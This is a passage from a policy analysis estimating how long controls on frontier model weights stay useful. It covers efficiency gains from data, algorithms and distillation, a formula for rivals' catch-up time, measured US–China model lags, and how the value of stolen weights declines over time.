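Millidge suggested testing this directly by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Dwarkesh Patel's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports such an experiment, which combined public model recipes from 2019 to 2025, starting with GPT-2 and ending with OLMo-2, with public text collections from the same years. At 10^19 FLOP, better data cut the compute needed for a given score on ten fairly easy tests by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Changing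 both together cut it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, well below the factor of 44 expected if the two savings multiplied.

A rival can use many of these savings without the leader's help, since every recipe and text collection in the experiment was public. Data that a leader commissions from experts usually stays private, but a rival with enough money can commission its own.

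The 12-fold saving may not hold for large models. Patel argues that a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one can absorb almost anything useful. Forethought cites a paper finding that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter the data at all. If that is right, better filtering helps small developers most, unlike the Transformer, which helped large ones most.

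### Byrnes's breakdown

Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) divides progress into five categories:

- improvements to the core learning algorithm
- methods that let models handle long texts
- tuning for particular hardware and training set-ups
- better data, including distillation
- changes such as reasoning training, which add abilities and are hard to express as savings

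Byrnes thinks that, apart from the Transformer itself with well-chosen settings, the core algorithm has improved less than tenfold since 2018. As a check, he considers nanochat, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains a model as good as GPT-2 for $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He suggests that this 600-fold fall might combine factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from hardware tuning and 8 from better data.

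Of these, only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations. On his figures, the compute needed to match GPT-2 therefore fell 40-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. This is close to the rate in Patel's experiment and far below the roughly tenfold a year estimated for recent, much stronger models. The difference could come from scale-dependence, post-training or distillation, none of which matters much for cheap replicas of GPT-2.

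Byrnes's breakdown is an educated guess. He says he has no experience training language models, and he chose factors that multiply to the right total. One commenter objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only six innovations, whereas recent papers on DeepSeek's models and Moonshot's Kimi K2 describe many more. The commenter also noted that DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher matched two 2023 model families on a common-sense test with about a tenth of their compute, without distillation. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books, so data could explain this result too.

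Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Gundlach and colleagues measure error at predicting text, while Millidge is interested in performance on useful tasks. One of Gundlach's co-authors commented under *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a forum post that reproduces Millidge's essay. He said that their paper does not attribute the unexplained part of the saving to data, and that their measure misses many improvements that make models more useful. The shelf life of weight controls depends on performance on useful tasks, so data probably matters more to it than the error curves suggest.

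### Post-training

One important form of post-training is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model tries each problem many times, and the developer adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. Ho and colleagues estimate that early reasoning models gained about as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the pre-training compute. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so its gains over 18 months came from post-training alone.

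A rival that already has a good base model can do post-training independently. DeepSeek has published its methods, including the reinforcement learning behind its R1 reasoning model. But reinforcement learning works only if the model can already solve some of the problems, and Forethought cites several studies in which small models stopped improving far sooner than large ones. Forethought therefore expects the gains from post-training to depend on scale as well, though nobody has measured this cleanly.

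Post-training is also hard to separate from data. The checkable problems are a form of data, and they were of little use until researchers worked out how to train on them.

### How distillation lowers the bill

Ordinary text shows a model only which word came next. A stronger model, the teacher, can provide a probability for every possible next word, or a worked solution in place of a bare answer. The weaker model, the student, learns more from each such example and so needs fewer.

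*Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) splits the cost into running the teacher and training the student. As a standard approximation, running a model with N weights over D tokens, which are short pieces of text, takes 2ND operations, and training it on them takes 6ND. This gives

distillation compute ≈ 2 × N_teacher × D + 6 × N_student × D

If the teacher is ten times the size of the student, running the teacher takes about three-quarters of the total compute. But when a rival buys answers from the leader, the teacher runs on the leader's chips. The rival needs its own chips only to train the student, which makes distillation especially attractive to a rival who is short of chips.

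DistilBERT was 40% smaller than its teacher, BERT, and took about 3% as much compute to train. That 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT, which had to be trained first.

*Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) gives more recent figures. The teacher had 8 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The developers then trained students with 0.5, 1.5 and 4 billion weights on only 1.7 trillion tokens. The whole family took less than 12% of the teacher's training compute. The 1.5-billion-weight student took 0.8 × 10^22 FLOP, while two models of similar size trained without this teacher, EuroLLM-1.7B and SmolLM2-1.7B, took 1.7 × 10^22 and 5.6 × 10^22. Distillation therefore reduced training compute by a factor of about two to seven compared with other small models, with competitive results, but the students did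 not equal the teacher.

The Apertus developers also had access to the teacher's full probabilities, whereas a rival using a closed-weight model usually gets only text. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested how much a small model can learn from text alone by training Meta's Llama-3.2-3B on worked solutions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the model scored 3% after training on only questions and final answers, and 52% to 55% after training on the worked solutions. The worked solutions helped much less on the harder MATH test, where the model scored 11% without them and 12% to 16% with them. A larger model might well have learned more.

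### Rivals with little compute

The extrapolated gains are 155-fold at 10^18 FLOP and 21,400-fold at the frontier, so small developers appear to have missed most of the benefit of scale-dependent innovations. How long controls on model weights stay useful, however, depends on the saving at the capability level a rival wants to match.

Suppose a guarded model took 10^25 FLOP to train, and someone then publishes a method that halves the compute needed for very small models but cuts it 50-fold for models as capable as the guarded one. A rival with 2 × 10^23 FLOP can now train an equivalent model, so guarding the weights no longer keeps that capability from it. A rival with only 10^20 FLOP can train a slightly better small model, but still nothing close to the guarded one. The fact that savings depend on scale therefore does little to keep weight controls useful against a rival with substantial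 compute, although it may keep them useful against small groups for much longer.

DeepSeek belongs with the larger rivals because it had enough compute to use mixture-of-experts and other methods that work best at scale, although export controls had limited its access to the best chips. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took about 31 million on more powerful H100s (Josephson, 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*).

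Past gains are a poor guide to how much more rivals will save. Every serious developer already uses Transformers and the Chinchilla correction, so neither makes it cheaper to match a model trained with both. Gundlach and colleagues find that as developers train ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, the efficiency advantage appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM but stays at twofold when measured against an ordinary Transformer. If future savings also come from a few scale-dependent innovations, the cost of matching a guarded model may fall in sudden drops rather than steadily.

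### Rivals who learn from the leader

Distillation makes existing capabilities cheaper to reach but doesn't create new ones at the frontier. Ho imagines a world where nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Distillation would let developers reach existing capabilities with less compute, but training with the full 10^25 FLOP would not take them any further than before. A rival that relies on a leader's outputs also can't start until it can query the leader's model.

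Rivals who do more than distil could exceed this ceiling. A rival could use distillation to get a decent base model and then improve it with reinforcement learning on checkable problems. The student could overtake its teacher on those problems because the checker, not the teacher, determines which answers are right. But the rival would then need the compute and tasks for its own post-training, and would no longer depend on the leader alone.

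Followers also benefit each time the leader improves. Byrnes argues that a student of fixed size learns more from a better teacher, so a 40-billion-weight student of a newer model might equal a 100-billion-weight student of an older one. A rival can keep up this way as long as it has access to the leader's latest models. If it loses that access, it can still distil from open-weight models, but otherwise it has to make progress by itself.

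### Methods that spread without the weights

Controls on model weights do not stop methods from spreading. The Transformer, the Chinchilla correction and many of DeepSeek's techniques are described in public papers, and the 15-fold saving in Patel's experiment came entirely from public recipes and text collections.

Leading companies keep other methods secret. Mertens and colleagues found large differences in efficiency between developers, which suggests that some of these methods matter. Forethought argues that scale-dependent methods are hard to keep from rivals with a lot of compute, because at large scale even a clumsy version clearly beats the old approach. If the Transformer were first invented today, a badly built one might be only 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, rather than the 1,000 times of a good one, but the improvement would still be obvious. A small laboratory could test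 the same idea and see little benefit.

Josephson similarly concludes that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* objects that the three largest advances Josephson identifies all began at tiny scale, but accepts that developers probably refined the modern versions in larger experiments. If good ideas show their value in small experiments, secrecy protects a leader less, because many more rivals could find the same methods on their own.

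## How long it takes a rival to train an equivalent model

How long a rival needs depends on how quickly the compute required for a given capability falls, and on how much less compute the rival has than was used to train the guarded model. If the requirement falls tenfold a year, a large Chinese laboratory would need about eight months to train an equivalent of a recent American frontier model, and a small group would need about three years. In most tests of released models, Chinese developers are four to eight months behind American ones. But they kept up partly by using American chips and learning from American models' answers, and would probably be about a year behind without that help.

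### A formula for shelf life

Let C be the guarded model's training compute, and B the largest training run the rival can afford on the day the model is finished. With catch-up progress of g a year, an equivalent takes C / g^t after t years. The rival's budget may also grow by a factor h each year, which brings it to B × h^t. The rival can train an equivalent after T years, when the budget meets the requirement:

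C / g^T = B × h^T

Taking logarithms and solving for T gives

T = ln(C/B) / ln(g × h)

This is rough arithmetic, not a published model of how laboratories compete. A rival with a constant budget (h = 1) and a fifth of the necessary compute has to wait until the requirement has halved 2.3 times. At g = 10, each halving takes 3.6 months, so the wait is 8.4 months.

That example uses C = 10^26 FLOP and B = 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI speculatively estimates 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5 and 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, so 10^26 is a plausible size for a frontier run. Its estimate for Qwen3-Max, a large Chinese model that Alibaba released in September 2025, is 1.5 × 10^25 and is equally speculative. For a small group, suppose B = 10^23, about what Alibaba used to train Qwen-7B in 2023.

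| Catch-up progress g | Large laboratory, h = 1 | Large laboratory, h = 2 | Small group, h = 1 | Small group, h = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 months | 11 months | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 10 | 8 months | 6 months | 3.0 years | 2.3 years |
| 60 | 5 months | 4 months | 1.7 years | 1.4 years |

With a constant budget, the large laboratory needs about 12 months at g = 5 and 6 months at g = 20, the two ends of the most likely range. A budget that doubles every year helps most when progress is slow, saving the laboratory about seven months at g = 3 and less than one month at g = 60.

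A doubling is a reasonable guess for h. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's training compute rose only from 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3 in December 2024 to 4.2 × 10^24 for V3.2 a year later, while Moonshot's nearly doubled in about half a year, from 3.0 × 10^24 for Kimi K2 to 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5. Both companies may have been able to afford larger runs than these.

The leader's compute grows too. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020. If the leader's next model, a year later, takes five times as much compute while the rival's budget has doubled, the rival's shortfall widens from 5-fold to 12.5-fold. With g = 10 and h = 2, the new model has a shelf life of ten months, compared with six for the old one. Shelf life therefore has to be calculated separately for each guarded model.

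The small group's figures deserve less trust than the large laboratory's. They depend on the compute needed for a given capability falling a thousandfold at a steady rate, and it may stop falling well before then. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho writes that he would be surprised if a distilled model could be a hundred times smaller than its teacher and keep the same broad capabilities. He cites models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Shrinking the student from 32 billion weights to 1.5 billion lowered its score on the MATH test from 94% to 84%, but lowered its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 62% to 34%. A small group might get a cheap model that does one thing well long before it could train a general equivalent.

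The formula can also greatly overestimate how long a rival needs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, took an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and scores 142.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. In May 2025 DeepSeek released an updated R1 that scores 142.2 and took an estimated 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP. At g = 10 the formula predicts that a rival with that compute budget would need 11 months, but DeepSeek took three. Anthropic may have trained its model inefficiently, DeepSeek may have learned from other companies' outputs, or the index may hide real differences between the models. Any of these would break the formula's assumptions that C was the least compute that could do the job at the time and that the rival worked alone.

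### Costs and delays outside the formula

A training run takes time as well as compute. Ho uses three months as an example. The Standard's *ByteDance targets mega AI model that could match Mythos scale* (2026), citing the Financial Times, gives three to six months as typical for pre-training alone. Analysts estimate g from the release dates of successive models, so g already includes the time followers spent on their runs. But if a rival can't start until somebody publishes the necessary method, T must also include the length of the run.

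The final run also accounts for a minority of a laboratory's research spending. Ho reports that MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai), two Chinese companies that follow the frontier, still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Epoch AI compared the compute spending in the companies' financial disclosures with the estimated training cost of models they released about a quarter later. A rival therefore needs a total budget several times the cost of a 2 × 10^25 FLOP run, unless it relies on recipes that others have already tested.

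Pre-training compute also measures less of the frontier laboratories' effort than it used to. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites SemiAnalysis' estimate that pre-training's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute would fall from 67% in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026, while post-training's share would rise from about 5% to 55%. If C counts only the pre-training run, it misses most of what a rival would have to reproduce.

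Some of that work depends more on people than on chips. Qian puts DeepSeek's headcount at a twentieth of Anthropic's at the end of 2025, and salaries at Chinese laboratories at roughly an eighth of American ones. Ho finds a smaller difference for early-career researchers, whom OpenAI and Anthropic pay about twice as much as DeepSeek does after adjusting for purchasing power. Few researchers of Chinese origin have left American institutions; of 100 who worked at one in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

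Keeping methods secret delays rivals, though often only briefly. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information. Several laboratories followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Both cases support Ho's suggestion that a breakthrough prompts others to try harder because they now know it can work. But they may make copying look faster than it usually is, because people remember the successes, and a method that nobody managed to copy would leave no such record.

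Followers can pay less for specialised data than leaders do. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that leading laboratories pay a premium for the newest datasets and reinforcement-learning environments, which are sets of practice tasks with automatic scoring. Some months later, vendors often sell the same material more widely and at a much lower price. A rival who waits can spend the savings on compute.

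For closed models from 2026, the training compute, C, may be the largest unknown. Epoch AI gives no figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a guarded model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^26, the large laboratory's wait at g = 10 would rise from 8 months to 17.

### Lags between released models

The observed lag is the time between a leading model's release and the release of a rival's model that performs as well. It can be measured without knowing how much compute either developer used. Epoch AI measures lags with its capabilities index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, and DeepSeek published its own estimate of that model's lag. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a more recent comparison by Epoch AI.

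| Measured by | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model and the frontier, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter rule |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models and the US frontier since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, April 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
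| Epoch AI, reported by Tom's Hardware | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. The lag is the number of days between the two dates. To test for significance, Epoch AI resampled the test scores many times and recalculated the index each time. It treated the open-weight model as having plausibly caught up if that model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations.

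This rule is generous because a model can pass it while scoring lower in 95% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the average lag rose to six months. The score gap also fits the longer figure better. Open-weight models trailed by an average of eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

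A lag of this kind also understates shelf life because Epoch AI counts back to the last day on which an old model was still good enough to be at the frontier. Leading models arrive in steps, so that day can be months after the old model's release. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.0 on the index. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 just missed that score with 149.9 in early April 2026, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed it with 151.6 on 20 April, more than eight months after GPT-5's release. Someone guarding GPT-5's weights would care about those eight months, but Epoch AI's method gives Kimi K2.6 a lag of only five months, because it counts from the November 2025 release of Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5.

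CAISI used a different method and reached a similar figure. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI ran nine tests in five fields (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and combined each model's results into a single capability rating, using a statistical approach similar to that of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high.

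The gap between the models varied greatly from test to test. On OTIS-AIME-2025, a mathematics test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which the model rewrites programs in another language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a set of difficult hacking challenges, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved an estimated 32%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 46% and GPT-5.5 solved 71%. If a government guards weights mainly because it fears the model will be used for hacking, an average over all five fields may understate how far the rival trails in that ability.

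DeepSeek's own results made its model look more advanced. CAISI read them as putting V4 Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek claimed less in its technical paper, saying that V4 trails the best models by about three to six months. Estimates of the model's lag therefore range from two to eight months, depending on who chose the tests and who interpreted the results.

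CAISI's figure is the most useful of these for judging weight controls. CAISI is part of the US government, so it has an interest in the result, and outsiders can't rerun its private tests. But it committed to a set of tests before seeing the scores, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check that it was running the model properly. Private tests are also harder for developers to prepare for.

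### When a match is not an equivalent

Tuning models to well-known tests, which Shah raised as an objection to Scher's estimates, can also make an observed lag look too short. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes buying training data for whatever benchmarks a company is behind on as standard across the industry. Interconnects thinks GLM-5.3's scores are real but expects the model to be narrower than Anthropic's Claude Fable or OpenAI's GPT Sol. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, and gives this as a reason its four-month estimate of the lag may be too short.

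Measures of how far Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, lags behind the leading models differ widely. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that it tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the text ranking on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, which suggests almost no lag. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, counts 19 wins over GPT-5.6 Sol but only 12 over Claude Fable 5 on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, a competitor, said that in his coding sessions Kimi K3 matched the best public models from the first quarter of the year, according to The Decoder. That would put it between three and a half and six and a half months behind.

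People's votes are a weak test of equivalence because many everyday questions don't need a frontier model. Ho notes that voters preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, although the smaller model does quite a bit worse on some other benchmarks. Two models can therefore rank close together in Arena and still differ greatly on hard tasks.

Ball also found Kimi K3 "very token hungry", meaning that it wrote a lot of text to get its results. Artificial Analysis, which publishes one of the main capability indexes, put Kimi K3's average cost at $0.94 per task, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol. As with Scher's pair of Qwen models, two models can get the same score while using different amounts of computation per answer.

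Changing the tests in an index can change the gap between two models even when the models stay the same. On an older version of Artificial Analysis' index, Claude Opus 5 scored 63 and GLM-5.2 scored 53, going by the figures in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. On version 4.3 they score 51 and 39, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GLM-5.2*. The gap grew from 10 points to 12.

A rival that matches a leading model can also fall behind again almost immediately. According to SemiAnalysis, open models first closed the gap in December 2024, when DeepSeek-V3 roughly equalled GPT-4o, which had been released seven months earlier. But OpenAI had already released a preview of o1 that September, and reasoning models reopened the gap in areas such as mathematics. For someone guarding GPT-4o's weights, however, the relevant fact was that DeepSeek had caught up with GPT-4o.

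Release dates, on the other hand, understate the American lead. Shelf life begins when a developer finishes a model, and the leading American companies often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's article adds about two months to the American lead for this reason, though that is its author's personal estimate. This would raise Epoch AI's average lag for Chinese models from seven months to about nine.

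### Lags achieved with American help

Even with a perfect measure of equivalence, these lags would not show how long controls on model weights stay useful, because Chinese laboratories did not train independently. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. The homegrown part comes from domestic compute, talent and data. The rest comes from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning staff and the use of American models in research.

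Distillation probably accounts for most of the difference between the lead that US laboratories' greater compute should give them and the smaller lead observed. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, made the most detailed estimate, which ChinaTalk's article describes. Leading US laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as their Chinese counterparts, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, the institute calculates that this should produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation shortens that lead by 6.5 months, which leaves a lead close to the one observed.

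The shelf-life formula gives the same pattern. A 16-fold shortfall and a 13-month wait imply that g × h is about 13, which would fit a rival whose budget doubles each year while the compute needed falls 6.5-fold a year. The non-profit 80,000 Hours compares the benefit of distillation to having four times as many chips. That would cut the shortfall from 16-fold to 4-fold and, because the formula is logarithmic, halve the wait.

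The estimate of 6.5 months is uncertain because the institute calibrated it on scarce evidence, such as experiments with models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which improved far more on some tests than on others. Other estimates are similar, however. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks a lag of three to six months could almost double without distillation. Ho guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. ChinaTalk's author thinks the total benefit of following closely is somewhat more than 6.5 months, because cheaper datasets and leaked research ideas also help.

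DeepSeek has published important efficiency improvements, and if Chinese engineers get more out of each chip than American ones do, little of the catching up depends on American models. But American laboratories can read those papers too, and they have far more compute for testing their own ideas. Ho sees no reason to expect laboratories with little compute to find new methods faster, and thinks the opposite more likely. His argument is about averages, so a single breakthrough could still upset it.

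Chinese laboratories also depend on foreign chips, so B in the formula is not purely domestic. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at the equivalent of 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Most of it belongs to domestic companies or is available to them through cloud services. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, or roughly a third of the country's compute. According to 80,000 Hours, American chips will provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027, and the largest source is rented time in data centres abroad. In 2025, for example, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers.

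If losing those chips cut a rival's largest possible training run to a third of its size, the wait T would rise by nearly six months at g = 10. This is a rough upper estimate for the short term, since a state could concentrate its remaining chips on a single project.

A few models suggest that China could do without American chips sooner than that. Meituan claims to have trained its 1.6-trillion-parameter LongCat-2.0 entirely on Chinese-made processors. Fortune (2026) reports that it performed as well as OpenAI and Anthropic releases from February, which were then about five months old. If Meituan's claim is true, domestic chips can support a large training run, though some of the training data could still have come from American models. LongCat-2.0 also seems to be an exception. Epoch AI infers from 1,604 job advertisements that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips to run models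 but rarely to pre-train large ones.

A Chinese laboratory that had to work alone would probably need about 13 months to match a frontier model, while one that can distil needs six to eight months. The calculation with g = 10 and a fivefold shortfall gave eight months, which agrees with the observed lags. This agreement supports the formula less than it appears to, because the estimates of g probably reflect some distillation too, so the formula may already include part of its effect.

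### Reports of a nine-month gap

In November 2026 Tom's Hardware reported a projection that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. The projection starts from Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and adds the expected effects of a tighter US rule on renting data-centre capacity to Chinese customers and of stronger safeguards against distillation. Reuters had reported that Zhipu postponed releases for lack of advanced chips, which is consistent with a widening gap but doesn't show how large the gap is.

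The article also cites Artificial Analysis' index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. This 18-point difference isn't comparable to the three points between Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 on the older version, because Artificial Analysis had just changed its methods and added tests on which Chinese models do worse. To convert the 18 points into months, someone would have to find out when an American model would first have scored 47 on the new version.

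The best direct measurement in the article is Epoch AI's finding that GLM-5.3 trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by six to seven months, which is about the average gap since 2023. Claude Fable 5.2 came out later and may have widened the gap, as Tom's Hardware suggests, but Chinese models have previously been as much as 14 months behind and then narrowed the gap. Even a nine-month gap would be within the range of the past few years.

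Nine months is still a sensible forecast. Based on the Institute for Progress's figures, we would expect that gap if new safeguards cut the benefit of distillation from the equivalent of four times as much compute to a little over twice as much. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, had said earlier in 2026 that the gap might be widening. The effect of the rental rule will take longer to appear. Pre-training takes months, so laboratories had probably started training the models they released in November before the rule existed, and the first models trained entirely under it are likely to arrive in 2027.

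## What a copy of the weights gives that retraining does not

A rival who obtains a frontier model's weights can run the model on perhaps a dozen chips. Training an equivalent takes thousands of chips and, for a large Chinese laboratory, most of a year. The copy's advantage shrinks every month because the rival would eventually have trained an equivalent itself. A rival that is seven months behind saves about two months if it takes a copy five months after the model is finished. A developer who guards every new model can still keep rivals from having the newest one, but this works less well if one leak can do lasting harm or speed up a rival's own research.

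### Copying compared with retraining

A rival needs compute, data and good methods to train an equivalent model. According to RAND, a rival with a copy of the weights needs only enough compute to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. It may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

| | With a copy | By training an equivalent |
|---|---|---|
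| Cost | Running costs | The training run and the experiments behind it |
| Time | Almost none | Roughly 6 to 13 months for a large laboratory, possibly years for a small group |
| Result | The same model | A model that may lack the ability the rival wanted |
| Hardware | A few chips | 10,000 to 100,000 chips |
| Further training | Starts from the finished model | Starts only after the rival's own run |

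RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, $78 million would pay for at least 15 trillion tokens, or more than 11 trillion words.

The weights of the top open-weight models take up about 1 TB, according to Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window*, which is also the source of the hardware figures here. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, so 13 of them could hold the weights, and two standard eight-chip servers would leave some memory free for running the model. Closed models may be larger, but they would still need far fewer chips to run than to train.

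A copy is also certain to be as good as the original. It includes everything the developer added in post-training, whereas a separately trained model may match the original only on popular tests.

A developer can't monitor a copy of the weights, switch it off or recall it, but it can close an account used to reach the model. In April 2026, for example, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

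A copy is also a good base for further training. Its holder can adapt it to a new task, remove its safeguards or use it as a teacher for smaller models. This last use, distillation, is more effective with a copy than through an API, because the holder can see the full word probabilities and no safeguard limits how much they can extract.

### How a copy loses value

Let L be the number of months after a model's completion at which a rival could train an equivalent, and a the model's age when the rival gets a copy. If the rival can start using the copy straight away,

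months saved = L − a

until a reaches L, after which the copy saves no time.

| Age of the model when copied | Months saved if L = 7 | Months saved if L = 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 7 | 13 |
| 2 months | 5 | 11 |
| 5 months | 2 | 8 |
| 7 months | 0 | 6 |
| 12 months | 0 | 1 |

Chinese models lag American ones by about seven months on average, and a Chinese laboratory that couldn't learn from American models would lag by an estimated 13 months. Stolen weights that are five months old would therefore save a laboratory about two months if it can distil American models and about eight if it can't. This means that better protection against distillation makes stolen weights more valuable.

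A copy also saves compute, and this benefit lasts longer than the time saved. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, training an equivalent model takes 38% of the original compute after five months and 26% after seven. A copy taken at seven months no longer gives the rival the capability any sooner, but it still frees the chips the rival would have used for training.

For a small group, L might be three years. But the copy loses most of its value as soon as anyone publishes an open-weight model that is equally good. For example, once Kimi K2.6 had passed GPT-5, a group that could download Kimi K2.6 would have had little use for a stolen copy of GPT-5, except for tasks on which GPT-5 was still better.

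Copies of weights lose value over time, so security can work by slowing a thief down. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a scheme that would make covertly copying weights take days or years instead of minutes or hours. If copying took a year, a rival seven months behind would have trained an equivalent model before the copy was complete.

### Guarding each new model in turn

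Suppose a leader finishes a new model every four months, and a rival needs seven months to match each one. The leader finishes model A at the start, model B in month 4 and model C in month 8. The rival matches A in month 7 and B in month 11, but each time the leader already has a better model. Guarding A's weights is useful for only seven months, but the rival never catches up if the leader guards every model.

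The performance effect means that the leader always has something new to guard. The burden doesn't keep growing, because the leader can relax its protection of A once all the rivals it worries about can match A. It has to guard at most two models at a time against the rival in this example.

Suppose A leaks on the day it is finished. The rival then has the best model in the world for four months, until the leader finishes B. Without the leak, the rival would have had an equivalent of A by month 7. If the rival hasn't used A to speed up its own work, and B's weights are safe, the leader regains its usual advantage.

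By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral. Far better models are now free to download, so neither leak still gives anyone much of an advantage.

A single leak matters more if the danger is that anyone has the capability at all, as with biological weapons, because a rival who has A keeps it even if the developer guards B. The developer also can't reliably undo the leak. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, partly because ordinary training already leaves many copies of the weights on different chips and in saved checkpoints. In this case, guarding A keeps the capability from the rival for seven months, and a leak on the first day eliminates that whole delay.

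### When a few months compound

A leak could also have lasting effects if the model speeds up AI research. Suppose a copy lets a rival do research s times as fast, and the rival gets the copy m months before it could have trained an equivalent. The rival then makes (s − 1) × m extra months of progress. At s = 1.5, getting the copy two months early gives the rival one extra month of progress, and getting it seven months early gives three and a half. At s = 10, getting it two months early gives 18 extra months.

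The rival keeps this progress after the copy is out of date. Its next model arrives sooner and may speed up research further, so s can rise. Guarding B no longer restores the old lead, because the rival can now train its own equivalent of B faster. *The Closing Window* therefore treats a model that can automate AI research as dangerous even if it can't do much direct harm, since running it might be enough to make rapid progress in algorithms.

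This advantage is limited because the leader has the same model and probably more chips, so its own research speeds up too. Much AI research also depends on experiments, and a copy of the weights doesn't provide the computing power to run them. In its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into research workflows. It counts the smaller importance of the weights alone as a reason against very costly security, but recommends much stronger protection for models that can automate AI research.

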